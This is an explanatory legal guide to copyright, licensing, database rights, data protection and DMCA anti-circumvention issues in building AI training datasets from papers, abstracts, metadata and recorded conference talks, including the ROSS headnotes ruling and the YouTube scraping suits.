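Developers who train a model on both CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC-SA papers cannot follow the cautious advice to release any model based on ShareAlike (SA) content under that content's licence, because CC BY-SA permits commercial use and CC BY-NC-SA forbids it.

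Datasets are different because they contain the text itself. Szkalej and Senftleben think that a curated dataset can be adapted material, in which case whoever publishes it must apply the SA licence. If the dataset contains only technically modified copies, they conclude that the papers still keep their licence and the publisher may not add restrictions. The classification mainly affects what the builder has added, such as summaries inserted into the text. They also warn that if a publisher drops the SA terms, its distribution infringes copyright, and a developer who downloads the dataset may lack the lawful access that the EU mining exceptions require.

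The two scholars question whether Creative Commons should accept that exceptions prevail, since this leaves SA with little effect wherever the law permits training. They propose instead that authors reserve their rights under the EU exception and then offer a special licence. Developers could train freely if they promised to release the model on SA terms and to pass the same duty to its users. Because this duty would be contractual, it would hold even if the model contained no protected text. The scholars concede that developers might use other material, and that the plan fits poorly with the open-licensing tradition of leaving exceptions intact. The plan also could not apply to research organisations.

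Martin Paul Eve expects academic work to have little legal protection against AI training. He still values the ShareAlike (SA) condition for reuse by people, because it stops large publishers from putting adapted open material into closed books (quoted in Library Learning Space, 2025).

### CC signals

Creative Commons' answer to these limits is a project called CC signals. It began in June 2025 as a set of preferences that creators could attach to their work, relying on social norms to make developers respect them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that an early draft contained four preferences and that a creator could apply up to two of them to a file. One was a request that developers give credit, at least by citing the dataset. Creative Commons planned a first working version for November 2025.

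Creative Commons never finalised that version. People who commented on the draft objected that preferences without enforcement would change little, according to the organisation's *Update on CC Signals* (2026). It also considered rewriting the licences but decided against it. It had designed them to control nothing beyond copyright, and its supporters disagree, perhaps irreconcilably, about whether anyone should try to control more. Under its trademark policy, a work with added restrictions on what the licence permits can no longer be presented as Creative Commons-licensed. A paper marked "CC BY, no AI training" is therefore ambiguous, and a cautious builder would leave it out or ask the author.

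Creative Commons announced in July 2026, in *Takeaways from a London Workshop on CC Signals*, that it would continue developing CC signals with a small group of pilot organisations. CC signals is now a standard contract for institutions that offer bulk access to their collections through downloads or an API. Harris lists the Wikimedia Foundation, Cambridge University Press and Assessment and MIT Open Learning among the attendees of a November meeting on the draft. Public testing should begin in early 2027.

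Stephen Downes, a longtime writer on open education, objects that the May plan for conditional access has "nothing to do with open access any more" and amounts to locking content down. Creative Commons answers that collections under pressure from AI companies will otherwise close entirely, and it wants to exempt public-interest uses. Unlike the licences, a contract that developers accept to get the files could require credit or payment even where an exception permits the copying. It would bind only those who accept it, so a developer who finds the same CC BY papers on another website would owe only what the licence requires.

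## Copyright in abstracts and bibliographic metadata

A database record for a research paper usually holds the title, authors, journal, date, an identifier such as a DOI, and the abstract. Most of these entries are facts that anyone may copy, but the abstract is a paragraph or two of the authors' own prose. Kramer (2024), in *More open abstracts?*, observes that people treat abstracts both as metadata, which copyright generally doesn't protect, and as part of creative works, which it does. Copyright very probably protects most abstracts, so anyone who wants to copy them in bulk for a dataset needs a legal basis.

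### Titles, authors and dates

Copyright protects only original works, which in US law means works the author created independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. The Supreme Court held in *Feist* that an alphabetical telephone directory lacked that creativity, and a list of papers with their authors, journals and page numbers is similar. The US Copyright Office also refuses to register names, titles and short phrases. A dataset builder in the United States can therefore copy this metadata for millions of papers without a licence.

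Subject labels need more care because someone judged where each paper belongs. In *American Dental Association v. Delta Dental* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a classification of dental procedures was original enough for copyright. Copying one topic label per paper reproduces very little of such a scheme, but republishing the whole scheme with its descriptions could infringe.

### Originality and merger in a short abstract

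Suppose the abstract of the alloy paper reads: "We measured the melting point of the alloy by calorimetry. It melts at 1,412 °C. This is 30 °C below earlier estimates." Anyone may use the method, the value and the comparison. There are few other ways to word the second sentence, so the merger doctrine leaves it unprotected. The other two allow a little variation, but a court might well find all three too close to the bare facts to protect.

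Idea and expression merge in few abstracts. Someone writing a 200-word abstract decides whether to open with the problem or the result, which of six experiments to mention and how boldly to state the conclusion. Two co-authors writing it separately would produce different texts, which is good evidence that idea and expression have not merged. The plaintiffs in *Ho v. Taflove* had no such evidence, but the copyright owner of an abstract could easily supply it, sometimes just by comparing the preprint's abstract with the journal's.

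Where an author had little room for choice, courts may treat the copyright in an abstract as thin, meaning that only close copying infringes it. This doesn't help dataset builders much, because they copy abstracts word for word.

A merger defence is also hard to win early in a lawsuit. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Rapaport v. Nivoda* describes how a trial judge dismissed a suit over a price list on merger grounds. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived the suit because nobody had yet established how the plaintiff made the list or whether the prices could be expressed in only one way. A builder facing a claim over a million abstracts might likewise have to argue about their wording in detail, at some expense.

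European courts ask whether a text is its author's own intellectual creation. In *Infopaq* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that an extract of eleven words from a newspaper article could meet that test, so an ordinary abstract should meet it easily.

In the United Kingdom, section 60 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets people copy the abstract published with a scientific or technical article in a periodical without infringing copyright in the abstract or the article, unless a certified licensing scheme applies. The exception implies that abstracts can be protected by copyright. The section also permits issuing copies to the public, but it does not mention putting abstracts online, which British law treats as a separate act. It therefore supports copying abstracts for training more clearly than it supports publishing them as a dataset.

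### The ruling on Westlaw's headnotes

The closest recent American authority concerns summaries of court judgments. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, places headnotes above each judgment, each stating one point of law. Its competitor ROSS Intelligence built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judgments. ROSS trained it on about 25,000 memos written by contractors, who used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. The trial court found it beyond reasonable dispute that 2,243 headnotes had been copied.

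On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld that judgment in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the materials "possess a creative spark" and are copyrightable, and the court rejected ROSS's fair use defence. Under Westlaw's rules, editors keep a headnote to 800 characters where possible, include only the essential facts and generally follow the court's own language. But each headnote must make sense to a reader who doesn't have the judgment.

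In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left the question of originality to a jury, as his later opinion on FindLaw recounts. By February 2025 he thought headnotes were clearly original. He called the threshold for originality "extremely low", and Jenner & Block's *Court decides that use of copyrighted works in AI training* explains that distilling a judgment into a headnote can meet it. The ABA Journal quotes his comparison of the editor to a sculptor, who makes something original by choosing which parts of a block of marble to cut away. On this reasoning, even a headnote copied word for word from a judgment is original, because the editor chose which words to take.

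According to Law360, a legal news service, ROSS objected to the judge's statement that all headnotes "have original value as individual works". ROSS argued that a sentence with no copyright inside a judgment cannot acquire it when someone copies it out. This is a good objection for headnotes that quote a single sentence, because the sculptor comparison, taken literally, would give copyright to a reader who underlined the best line on a page.

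Several outside parties made the same argument in briefs to the Third Circuit. The copyright lawyer Heather Meeker (2025) argued that headnotes lack enough creativity, and that such short summaries leave little choice of words, so idea and expression merge. A group of legal technology companies also relied on merger in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025). An example headnote, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware made up because the real ones were under seal, illustrates the argument. It concerns whether originality means independent creation plus "some minimal degree of creativity", and there are few short ways to say that.

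Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the appeal court got the merger doctrine wrong. The ruling may not be final. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that ROSS has asked all the judges of the Third Circuit to reconsider it.

### From headnotes to abstracts

The ruling makes it hard to argue that an abstract is too short for copyright. Eight hundred characters is roughly 130 words, and many abstracts are longer. The writer of an abstract, like the writer of a headnote, has to select what matters from a much longer text and make it clear to someone who hasn't read that text.

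In one respect, an abstract has a stronger claim to copyright than a Westlaw headnote. Westlaw's editors summarised judgments that nobody owns, often in the judges' own words, so the court had to look for originality in what the editors added. Researchers write both the abstract and the paper it summarises. Copying from the paper instead would not help a builder, because the paper is normally under copyright too.

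Merger could still matter more for scientific writing than for legal writing, because a legal rule can usually be worded in several ways without changing its meaning, while a report of a measurement often can't. The *Ho* court was receptive to applying merger to a scientific paper. The Third Circuit's decision binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, and *Ho* comes from a different circuit, so a court elsewhere could follow either decision in a case about a very technical abstract.

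It is also unclear whether an abstract is a complete work or a small part of the article. A headnote has a different author and owner from the judgment, but an abstract usually shares both with its paper. The distinction hardly affects whether copying infringes, since copying a substantial part of a work is enough, but it does affect how much of the work a court thinks the builder took, which is one of the four fair use factors. It may also affect damages, because US statutory damages are set per work. A builder who copies only abstracts would argue that each is a fiftieth of an article, but publishers that sell abstracts separately could reasonably reply that each is a complete work.

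### Which databases give permission

arXiv is the simplest source. It applies CC0 to its descriptive metadata, and it counts the abstract as part of that metadata. arXiv's *Policy for metadata harvesting* allows reuse in commercial and non-commercial systems. A company can therefore train on the abstract of a paper whose full text carries arXiv's restrictive default licence.

Like a CC BY label, the CC0 dedication works only if the author still held the rights when posting the paper. Authors who submitted papers in the 1990s may not have explicitly agreed to CC0. For most recent preprints, though, arXiv's copy of an abstract is safer to use than the nearly identical one on the publisher's website.

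The US National Library of Medicine, which runs the biomedical literature index PubMed, claims no copyright in PubMed's abstracts but warns that publishers or authors may. Many records carry a publisher's copyright line. An abstract's inclusion in this free government database therefore does not give permission to reuse it.

Crossref, which registers DOIs for publishers, distributes the metadata its members deposit. It adds no restrictions of its own, but it too warns that some abstracts may be under copyright. Many publishers deposit no abstracts at all. The Initiative for Open Abstracts, a campaign launched in September 2020, asks them to make their abstracts openly available, preferably through Crossref. Kramer reports that the share of current journal articles with an abstract in Crossref rose from 21 per cent at the launch to 52 per cent in October 2024. Depositing an abstract makes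 it easy to obtain but does not by itself license it, although a publisher that has signed up to unrestricted availability would be in a poor position to sue.

### The removals from OpenAlex

OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works, has many abstracts that Crossref lacks. It collects abstracts from PubMed and publishers' web pages, and it inherited others from Microsoft Academic Graph, an index that closed in December 2021. In October 2024 OpenAlex held abstracts for 83 per cent of the journal articles from 2022 to 2024 that had Crossref DOIs, while Crossref held them for 52 per cent of those articles.

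OpenAlex publishes its data under CC0, but it cannot waive publishers' rights. In November 2022 it removed the abstracts of Springer Nature articles that were not open access. In *Springer-Nature journals missing abstracts?* (Augustyn, 2023), a user complained that even *Nature* had lost its abstracts. Casey Meyer, an OpenAlex developer, replied that the cause was copyright and licensing, and that most of the removed abstracts had come from Microsoft's index without an open licence.

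OpenAlex removed the abstracts of Elsevier's closed articles in November 2024. Before then, it had abstracts for 82 per cent of Elsevier's articles. Kramer expected the change to remove about 1.1 million abstracts of current articles, and up to 11.5 million across all years. In October 2024, two years after a similar removal for Springer Nature, OpenAlex had abstracts for 48 per cent of that publisher's articles, compared with 34 per cent in Crossref. The difference arises because Springer Nature deposits abstracts in Crossref only for CC BY articles, while OpenAlex also keeps those of articles with a free copy in a repository.

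In the discussion that followed Kramer's *Blogpost comparing abstract coverage in Crossref and OpenAlex* (2024), Aaron Tay reported that search tools built on another index, Semantic Scholar, could also no longer show some Springer and Elsevier abstracts. Kramer links the removals to commercial interests. Elsevier had announced an AI tool that draws heavily on abstracts, and had sold another developer the right to use and display its abstracts.

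No court ordered these removals, so they show what publishers claim and how cautious OpenAlex is, not what the law requires. Jason Priem, who heads OpenAlex, nevertheless agrees with the publishers that abstracts are under copyright. In December 2025 he told a French-speaking user meeting that every lawyer he had consulted held this view, at least for the United States (Priem, 2025, *Questions/Answers*). He added that he is not a lawyer and that the owner can choose CC0 or a Creative Commons licence.

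OpenAlex stores each abstract as an inverted index, a list of its words and the positions where each occurs. For "the alloy melts and the mould cracks", the entry for "the" would be positions 0 and 4. A few lines of code can turn the index back into the original text. Storing an abstract this way is therefore unlikely to avoid copyright, since US law counts something as a copy if a machine can recover the work from it.

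Builders who downloaded OpenAlex before the removals still have the abstracts in files labelled CC0. That label was never good evidence of permission to use abstracts from closed articles. If builders rely on fair use or a mining exception, the removals don't change their legal position much, but they should record that basis and drop the CC0 label.

### The database right

In the EU, a collection of facts can be protected even if the facts themselves are not. A 1996 directive gives the maker of a database a right separate from copyright if obtaining, verifying or presenting its contents took a substantial investment. For fifteen years, the maker can stop others from extracting or reusing all or a substantial part of the contents. Because the right protects investment, the database does not have to be creative, and the right exists alongside any copyright in the individual items. The United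 States has no equivalent, because *Feist* rejected the idea that hard work alone earns copyright.

CORE, a British service that collects open-access papers from repositories, disclaims ownership of the individual records and papers in its *Terms & Conditions* but reserves database rights, citing the cost of obtaining, processing and serving the data. Its licence covers only those rights and the information CORE itself creates. Someone who copies a large part of the collection may therefore need CORE's permission for the database and a separate legal basis for each abstract or paper. Since the United Kingdom left the EU, British makers no longer gain the EU database right in new databases, but the UK has its own version.

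CORE offers some datasets under an open licence that requires credit. For the others, it may grant free use to individuals and public research organisations, but it asks anyone building a potentially commercial product to contact it first. It plans to release factual metadata openly, possibly under CC0, and to offer abstracts and full texts on conditions for lawful mining. arXiv instead groups abstracts with titles.

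### A reseller's ban on training

A contract can restrict data that no copyright or database right protects. SciSpace, a company that sells access to research literature through an API, takes metadata from arXiv, Crossref, PubMed, OpenAlex and publishers. SciSpace's *Content licensing and permitted use* lets customers store titles, authors and dates, and pass them on with credit and a DOI link, but forbids training a model on them. The terms are stricter for abstracts, which customers may keep for only 30 days and may not redistribute.

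A customer who trains a classifier on arXiv titles and abstracts obtained from SciSpace probably faces no copyright claim, because the CC0 dedication is permanent and SciSpace cannot undo it. But CC0 imposes no conditions, so it does not stop a reseller from adding its own to the service it sells. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an American appeals court enforced such a term against a buyer who had agreed not to make commercial use of a database of uncopyrighted telephone listings. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court refused to enforce a website's contractual ban on copying song lyrics the website did not own, because the claim was too close to a copyright claim. SciSpace's position falls somewhere between the two. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015) that the Database Directive's protections for lawful users do not limit contracts over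 databases that neither copyright nor the database right covers, which favours the reseller.

SciSpace also bans training on open-access full text. That ban is harder to defend because CC BY, unlike CC0, forbids anyone who shares a licensed paper from adding terms that restrict what recipients may do with it.

A builder who is not a SciSpace customer can download the same titles and abstracts from arXiv and train on them freely. A builder who uses both sources should record where each entry came from, because the two copies may be identical.

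## Recorded talks: speakers, slides, hosts and video platforms

A recorded talk is several works in law, though it can look like another version of the paper because databases often link the two. Suppose the alloy paper's first author presents it at a conference. She speaks from notes and shows slides, including a phase diagram from another group's article and a clip from a steelmaker's promotional film. The organisers film her and put the video on YouTube. A builder who wants to use the whole video as training data needs a legal basis for every part of it.

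### The layers of rights

| Part of the talk | Who usually holds the rights | Who can give permission |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken words | The speaker, or a company that employs the speaker | The holder, and the organisers if the speaker let them license the talk to others |
| Slides | Whoever made them, often several co-authors | As for the words |
| Borrowed figures, clips and music | Third parties | Only those third parties |
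| The recording | The organisers, or the video company they hired | Whichever of them the contract names as owner |
| The performance, in some countries | The speaker | The speaker |
| Voice, face and personal data | The speaker, and anyone else seen or heard | Each person, though data protection law allows some uses without consent |

Speakers do not lose copyright in a talk by delivering it in public. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that Martin Luther King had not put his "I Have a Dream" speech in the public domain by delivering it to a vast crowd and the press. CBS had used its own footage of the speech in a documentary without permission. In *Williams v. Weisser* (1969), a California appeals court held that a UCLA anthropology professor, not the university, owned his lectures, and that a business had infringed his rights by selling notes it had paid a student to take.

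Under US federal law, a speaker has copyright in her words only once she, or someone with her permission, has written them down or recorded them. A speaker who improvises therefore acquires copyright when she lets the organisers film her, while one who reads from her own script already has it. In the United Kingdom, copyright in spoken words arises when anyone records them, even without the speaker's permission.

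The recording of a talk has its own owner. In the United States, a recording needs some originality to be protected by copyright. Choosing camera angles and cuts provides it, but the claim is weak if nobody touched the camera during the talk. British and EU law give the producer a right in the film whether or not the filming was creative. British law also gives performers rights, and its definition of a performance includes reading or reciting a literary work, so a lecturer who reads a prepared text probably qualifies. It is less clear that someone talking freely over slides does. The United States has no general equivalent for lecturers.

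### A CC BY paper and its talk

The CC BY licence on the alloy paper covers only the paper. The speaker's live explanation, her new slides and the recording are separate works, and the authors could not have licensed the recording with the paper because they do not own it. Any paragraph she reads aloud from the paper is still under CC BY, and a builder may copy the paper's own figures from the paper even though they also appear on the slides, but neither of these permits copying the talk.

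The same limit applies in the other direction. When a conference releases a talk under CC BY, the paywalled article behind it stays paywalled.

### What speakers sign

IEEE has long used a copyright and consent form that authors sign with their papers. Under it, anyone who presents the work at an IEEE conference gives IEEE irrevocable worldwide permission to record, transcribe, distribute and license the talk and its slides. Speakers also let IEEE use their name, picture and voice to sell the resulting material, and give up privacy and publicity claims against IEEE.

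That wording probably allows IEEE to license transcripts of its talks to an AI company without asking the speakers again. A speaker seems able to license her own words too, because she gave IEEE permission to use the talk but did not transfer its copyright. The form does transfer copyright in the paper and any material that accompanies it, so IEEE may own the copyright in slides she submitted with the paper.

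ACM has used a narrower release. It allows ACM to record and transcribe a talk for its Digital Library and to sell it as part of an ACM product, but not to sell the talk on its own without the speaker's direct consent. A package of several thousand talks for AI training is arguably an ACM product, although few speakers probably had that in mind when they signed.

In releases of this kind, the speaker grants rights to the organisers but not to viewers. A dataset builder can use such a release only as evidence of whom to ask for permission.

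### What viewers may do

The ACL Anthology comes closest to offering talks as reusable data. It hosts many downloadable talk videos alongside the papers. ACL's CC BY 4.0 terms for its "materials" from 2016 onwards seem broad enough to cover videos, but a video's entry normally has no licence statement. Many entries from 2020 link to videos on SlidesLive instead of hosting them, and the Anthology's licence doesn't extend to a file on another company's site just because the Anthology links to it. A dataset builder has a good argument that CC BY covers the videos the Anthology hosts itself, and confirmation from ACL would strengthen it.

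SlidesLive films and hosts talks for large machine-learning conferences. Its right to license a recording depends on its contract with the organisers and on the speakers' releases, which viewers normally don't see. If a talk's page carries no public licence, the viewer has permission to watch it there. A builder who wants the file should ask the conference first.

YouTube offers uploaders two licences. Under the standard one, other users may use a video only through YouTube's features, such as playback and embedding, and get no right to use it "independent of the Service". YouTube's terms also forbid most automated access, and they forbid downloading unless YouTube provides for it or gives permission. Contract law determines how far website terms bind a scraper.

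The other option is a CC BY licence, which permits commercial training. But the uploader can license only the copyright, so YouTube's terms for using the site still apply. The simplest way to get a CC BY talk is to ask the uploader for the original file, which is also likely to have better sound.

In December 2024 YouTube added a setting, off by default, that lets channel owners allow particular AI companies, or all of them, to train on their videos. YouTube said at the time that the setting did not lift its ban on unauthorised scraping, so a builder may still be barred from downloading a video even if its owner has agreed to training.

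### Uploaders who license what they do not own

Anyone with a YouTube channel can apply the CC BY label, and YouTube does not check that the uploader owns the talk. It withholds the label from videos that its Content ID system has matched to a rights holder's file. That system is good at finding commercial music and films, but few speakers or conferences have supplied it with files to match.

An attendee might upload a phone recording of the alloy talk, or a university department might post a visitor's lecture without asking the visitor to sign anything. In both cases the uploader may own the recording and be able to license it, but can't license the words or the slides. Volunteers at Wikimedia Commons, the media library behind Wikipedia, so often find photographs offered under licenses the uploader had no right to grant that they call the practice "Flickrwashing".

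Under US copyright law, believing a false label does not excuse infringement, though good faith may reduce the damages. The builder's best protection is to accept CC BY labels only on the speaker's or organisers' channels, and to drop talks that appear elsewhere under stricter terms. This does not resolve the problem of the steelmaker's clip, but a builder can avoid most of it by keeping only the speech and the speaker's own slides.

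### Voice, face and personal data

A copyright licence does not settle how others may use a speaker's voice and face. The Creative Commons 4.0 licences expressly exclude publicity and privacy rights, although licensors agree not to assert their own so far as the licensed use requires. Organisers who release a video under one of these licences cannot waive those rights on the speaker's behalf.

The risk depends on the use, since training a speech recogniser on a talk extracts words from sound, while a voice generator trained on the same file might imitate the speaker. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), a federal judge in New York dismissed parts of a suit by two voice actors over AI copies of their voices but allowed them to pursue claims under state law, which protects a person's voice against commercial use. Two audiobook narrators brought a similar case against the voice company ElevenLabs, and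 ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026) lists that case as settled.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a recording of an identifiable speaker, or a transcript with the speaker's name on it, as personal data. Deleting the name makes little difference if searching for a distinctive sentence finds the video. Anyone who processes the data needs a legal ground under the regulation, such as consent. Universities may be able to rely on a task in the public interest, while companies usually claim "legitimate interests", which they have to weigh against the speaker's interests. Those processing the data must also inform the speakers unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A developer with a million videos can more easily argue that this exception applies than one with a few hundred talks by academics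 whose email addresses are on their slides.

Voice recordings count as specially protected biometric data under the GDPR only when someone uses technical processing to identify a person from them. Transcription alone does not do this, but software that recognises the same speaker across several talks might. Illinois law requires private organisations to obtain a written release before collecting a voiceprint, so a developer who needs only the words has good reason to turn speaker recognition off.

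### Section 1201 and digital locks

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, makes it unlawful to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. To circumvent means to decrypt, bypass or disable the measure without the copyright owner's authority. A person can violate section 1201 without infringing any copyright.

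Section 1201 distinguishes access controls, which keep a person from seeing a work, from copy controls, which let the person see the work but hinder copying. It forbids supplying tools that defeat either kind, but it forbids the act of circumvention only for access controls. Someone who defeats a copy control may still be liable for the copying under ordinary copyright law, where fair use is available as a defense. Most of the litigation over YouTube is about whether its barrier is an access control or a copy control.

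Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, a federal trial judge's ruling in Massachusetts, drew three principles from earlier cases:

- An access control need not keep everyone out. In *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017), film studios had encrypted DVDs that anyone with a licensed player could watch. A company that decrypted them with other software still circumvented an access control.
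- A measure does not control access if another way in is open. In *Lexmark* (2004), a printer maker put an authentication step in front of its software, but buyers could read the same software directly from the printer's memory. The court compared this to a house with a lock on the back door and none on the front.
- Using the authorised process without permission is not circumvention. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a company entered a website with a password issued to someone else. It had avoided the need for permission, the court held, but not the lock. Such conduct may of course break a contract or other laws.

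Two recent disputes concern what counts as an access control under section 1201. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had violated section 1201 by ignoring such files. Sookman (2025) analyses the whole case. By contrast, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a court held that Google's SearchGuard, which detects and blocks bots on its search results, is an access control, although people can read the results freely.

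Techdirt's *dmca 1201* reports that another federal judge dismissed Google's section 1201 suit against SerpApi, the same scraping company, but left Google free to refile. Courts may therefore differ on whether bot detection counts as a digital lock, depending partly on what the complaint alleges.

In the Reddit case, the AI search company Perplexity remained a defendant because Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity set the parameters and ran the queries itself. Hiring a scraping service does not reliably protect a builder from a circumvention claim. A builder who publishes a list of video links together with software for downloading them might also face the separate ban on supplying circumvention tools.

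Under version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences, licensors agree not to forbid the technical steps needed to use the work as licensed, including bypassing a technological measure. This appears to give the copyright owner's "authority" to bypass it. Version 3.0, which YouTube's CC BY option used for years, has no such clause, and neither version can waive YouTube's contractual rights.

### Fair use and the ban on circumvention

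Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement. A claim under section 1201(a) concerns how the defendant gained access to the work, and what the defendant did with it afterwards may be irrelevant. A researcher can therefore be liable for decrypting a film disc even if their analysis of the film is plainly fair use.

The statute leaves room for argument because section 1201(c) preserves defences to infringement, "including fair use". In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, read that as preserving fair use in infringement cases only. By contrast, the Federal Circuit required some link between the circumvention and infringement in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004). The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). If the link is necessary, a builder whose copying is fair use has a strong answer to a section 1201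 claim. The court in Reddit's case did not choose between the two views because it found a sufficient link anyway.

Most of the suits over YouTube downloads are in New York and California, where fair use is least likely to help, so the defendants have focused on what kind of barrier YouTube uses. Nvidia argued that Congress deliberately left it lawful to circumvent copy controls so that the public could make fair use of works (Kim, 2026, *Nvidia Says YouTubers' AI Scraping Suit Undermines Fair Use*). This is a reasonable account of the statute, but the argument succeeds only if YouTube's barrier is a copy control.

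Courts may award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so the total can be large. Owners can claim these damages without registering their copyright, which American owners must do before they sue for infringement. Few video makers register, which probably explains why the YouTube creators' suits rely on section 1201.

### The YouTube download suits

YouTube uses what the complaints call a "rolling cipher". As Saylor summarises the allegations, each video has a visible page containing the player and a hidden address for the media file, and YouTube encrypts that address with an algorithm it changes periodically. Whether the cipher controls access to the video or only copying remains an open question.

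Saylor's ruling came in *UMG v. Suno*, in which record companies had sued Suno, an AI music generator company, for copying their recordings. During the case they learned that Suno had taken the recordings from YouTube, and on 18 August 2026 the judge let them add a section 1201 claim. Suno had argued that the cipher could only be a copy control because anyone can stream the music free. Saylor replied that, on this reasoning, DVD encryption would stop being an access control if the studios gave away a free player with every disc. *Lexmark* did not help Suno either, because nobody had suggested a ready way to reach the recordings on YouTube other than through its player.

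The judge in the Suno case decided only that the claim was plausible. He did not know how YouTube's player handles the cipher or how the download software works, and said that the software might go through the authorised process, avoid it, or do something in between. Hellerstein (2026), in *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, had done the same in April in a similar case against Suno's rival Udio, and said that Udio could renew its arguments once there was evidence.

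The largest group of suits comes from YouTube creators led by Ted Entertainment, the company behind the channel h3h3 Productions. AI Law Wiki's *News Ted Entertainment Sues OpenAI Apple Amazon DMCA 2026* (2026) counts seven, against Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Snap, OpenAI, Apple and Amazon. The creators have so far won the early rounds that courts have reported:

- Judge Birotte refused to dismiss the suit against Snap on 19 August 2026, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026).
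- Judge Corley let the suit against ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, proceed on 2 October (MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) covers the ruling). She found it plausible that ByteDance had circumvented "at least some" of YouTube's protections, in the words of Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.
- Apple had argued that the creators chose the wrong part of the law, as Law360 reported. Judge Seeborg allowed them to continue on 9 October, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026).

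Runway AI, which makes a video generator, must face a separate suit by a creator in New York, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. The case against OpenAI has a hearing on 17 December 2026. In their brief, Ted Entertainment (2026) and the other creators argue that permission to stream a video is not permission to obtain the underlying file. Amazon calls the allegations against it "entirely speculative" because the creators have not tied it to particular datasets, as Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'* reports. Publishing a list of sources makes that defence harder to use, which unfortunately gives developers a reason not to publish one.

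Reports of these rulings tend to overstate them. In January 2026 a California magistrate judge let a YouTuber named Cordova proceed with a suit against another creator who had used his footage, and Slashdot reported that she had found the cipher to be an access control. The passage quoted in Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) shows that she held only that Cordova had "adequately pled" this. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true.

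The Second Circuit could settle more in an appeal by Yout, a service that lets people save YouTube videos. Yout sued the Recording Industry Association of America in 2020 for a ruling that it does not circumvent any technical protection, and lost in a Connecticut trial court in 2022. Van der Sar (2025), in *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*, reports that Yout says access to a video is unrestricted if any browser can open it, while the record industry says the right to watch a video does not include the right to download it. According to Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims*, Yout's supporters also argue that the trial court confused access controls with copy controls. The appeal was still pending when Hellerstein ruled in April 2026, and no decision seems to have followed by early December.

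The record companies and creators have the stronger argument so far, mainly because the DVD cases fit YouTube well. But those cases concerned discs that a viewer could play only on licensed equipment, and evidence about how YouTube serves its videos could still weaken the comparison. Until a court has heard that evidence, a builder who downloads talks from YouTube in the United States takes a legal risk, because every recent judge in these cases has declined to decide the question in the defendant's favour.

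### The exemption for text and data mining

Every three years, on the advice of the Copyright Office, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban on circumventing access controls. The October 2024 round renewed two exemptions for text and data mining. One covers motion pictures, which include recorded talks. The other covers literary works distributed electronically, except computer programs and collections compiled specifically for mining.

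The person who circumvents must be a researcher at a nonprofit university or college, or a student or IT employee acting at the researcher's direction. The sole purpose must be text and data mining for scholarly research and teaching. The institution must either own a lawful copy of each work or hold a licence without a time limit. The researchers may view the works only to verify their findings. The institution must also protect the collection with effective security measures and describe them to copyright owners who make a reasonable request. Since 2024, researchers at other nonprofit institutions have been able to use a collection for their own mining projects, through secure connections and with individual credentials.

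A company cannot use the exemption, even for pure research, and neither can a university that wants to publish the collection. The exemption for films applies to DVDs, Blu-ray discs and digital downloads. It does not cover YouTube streams, because a university that streams a talk neither owns a copy nor has a licence of unlimited duration. If the alloy conference sold its talks as encrypted downloads, a university could buy and mine them under the exemption. Its researchers would still need fair use or another legal basis for the copying, because the exemption lifts only the ban on bypassing encryption.

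The current exemptions run until October 2027 and lapse unless the Librarian renews them, so a project that will last longer should not assume the present terms. In the last round, the Copyright Office invited petitions in June 2023 for a rule that took effect in October 2024. On the same timetable, the next round would start in mid-2026 and end in October 2027. Renewal has usually been simple for exemptions that nobody seriously opposes, but extending them to streaming or to commercial researchers would need a new petition with evidence.

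### Five hundred transcripts

Suppose a university group downloads 500 conference talks from YouTube, transcribes them automatically and publishes only the transcripts, to avoid distributing anyone's video. This keeps the rights in the recordings and slides out of the publication, along with the speakers' faces and voices. But the transcripts still contain the speakers' words, which are their own copyright work. Publishing those words in full is close to what the note-taking business did in *Williams v. Weisser*.

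The YouTube creator David Millette sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had transcribed creators' videos to train its models. He brought similar cases against Google and Nvidia but later dropped them, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

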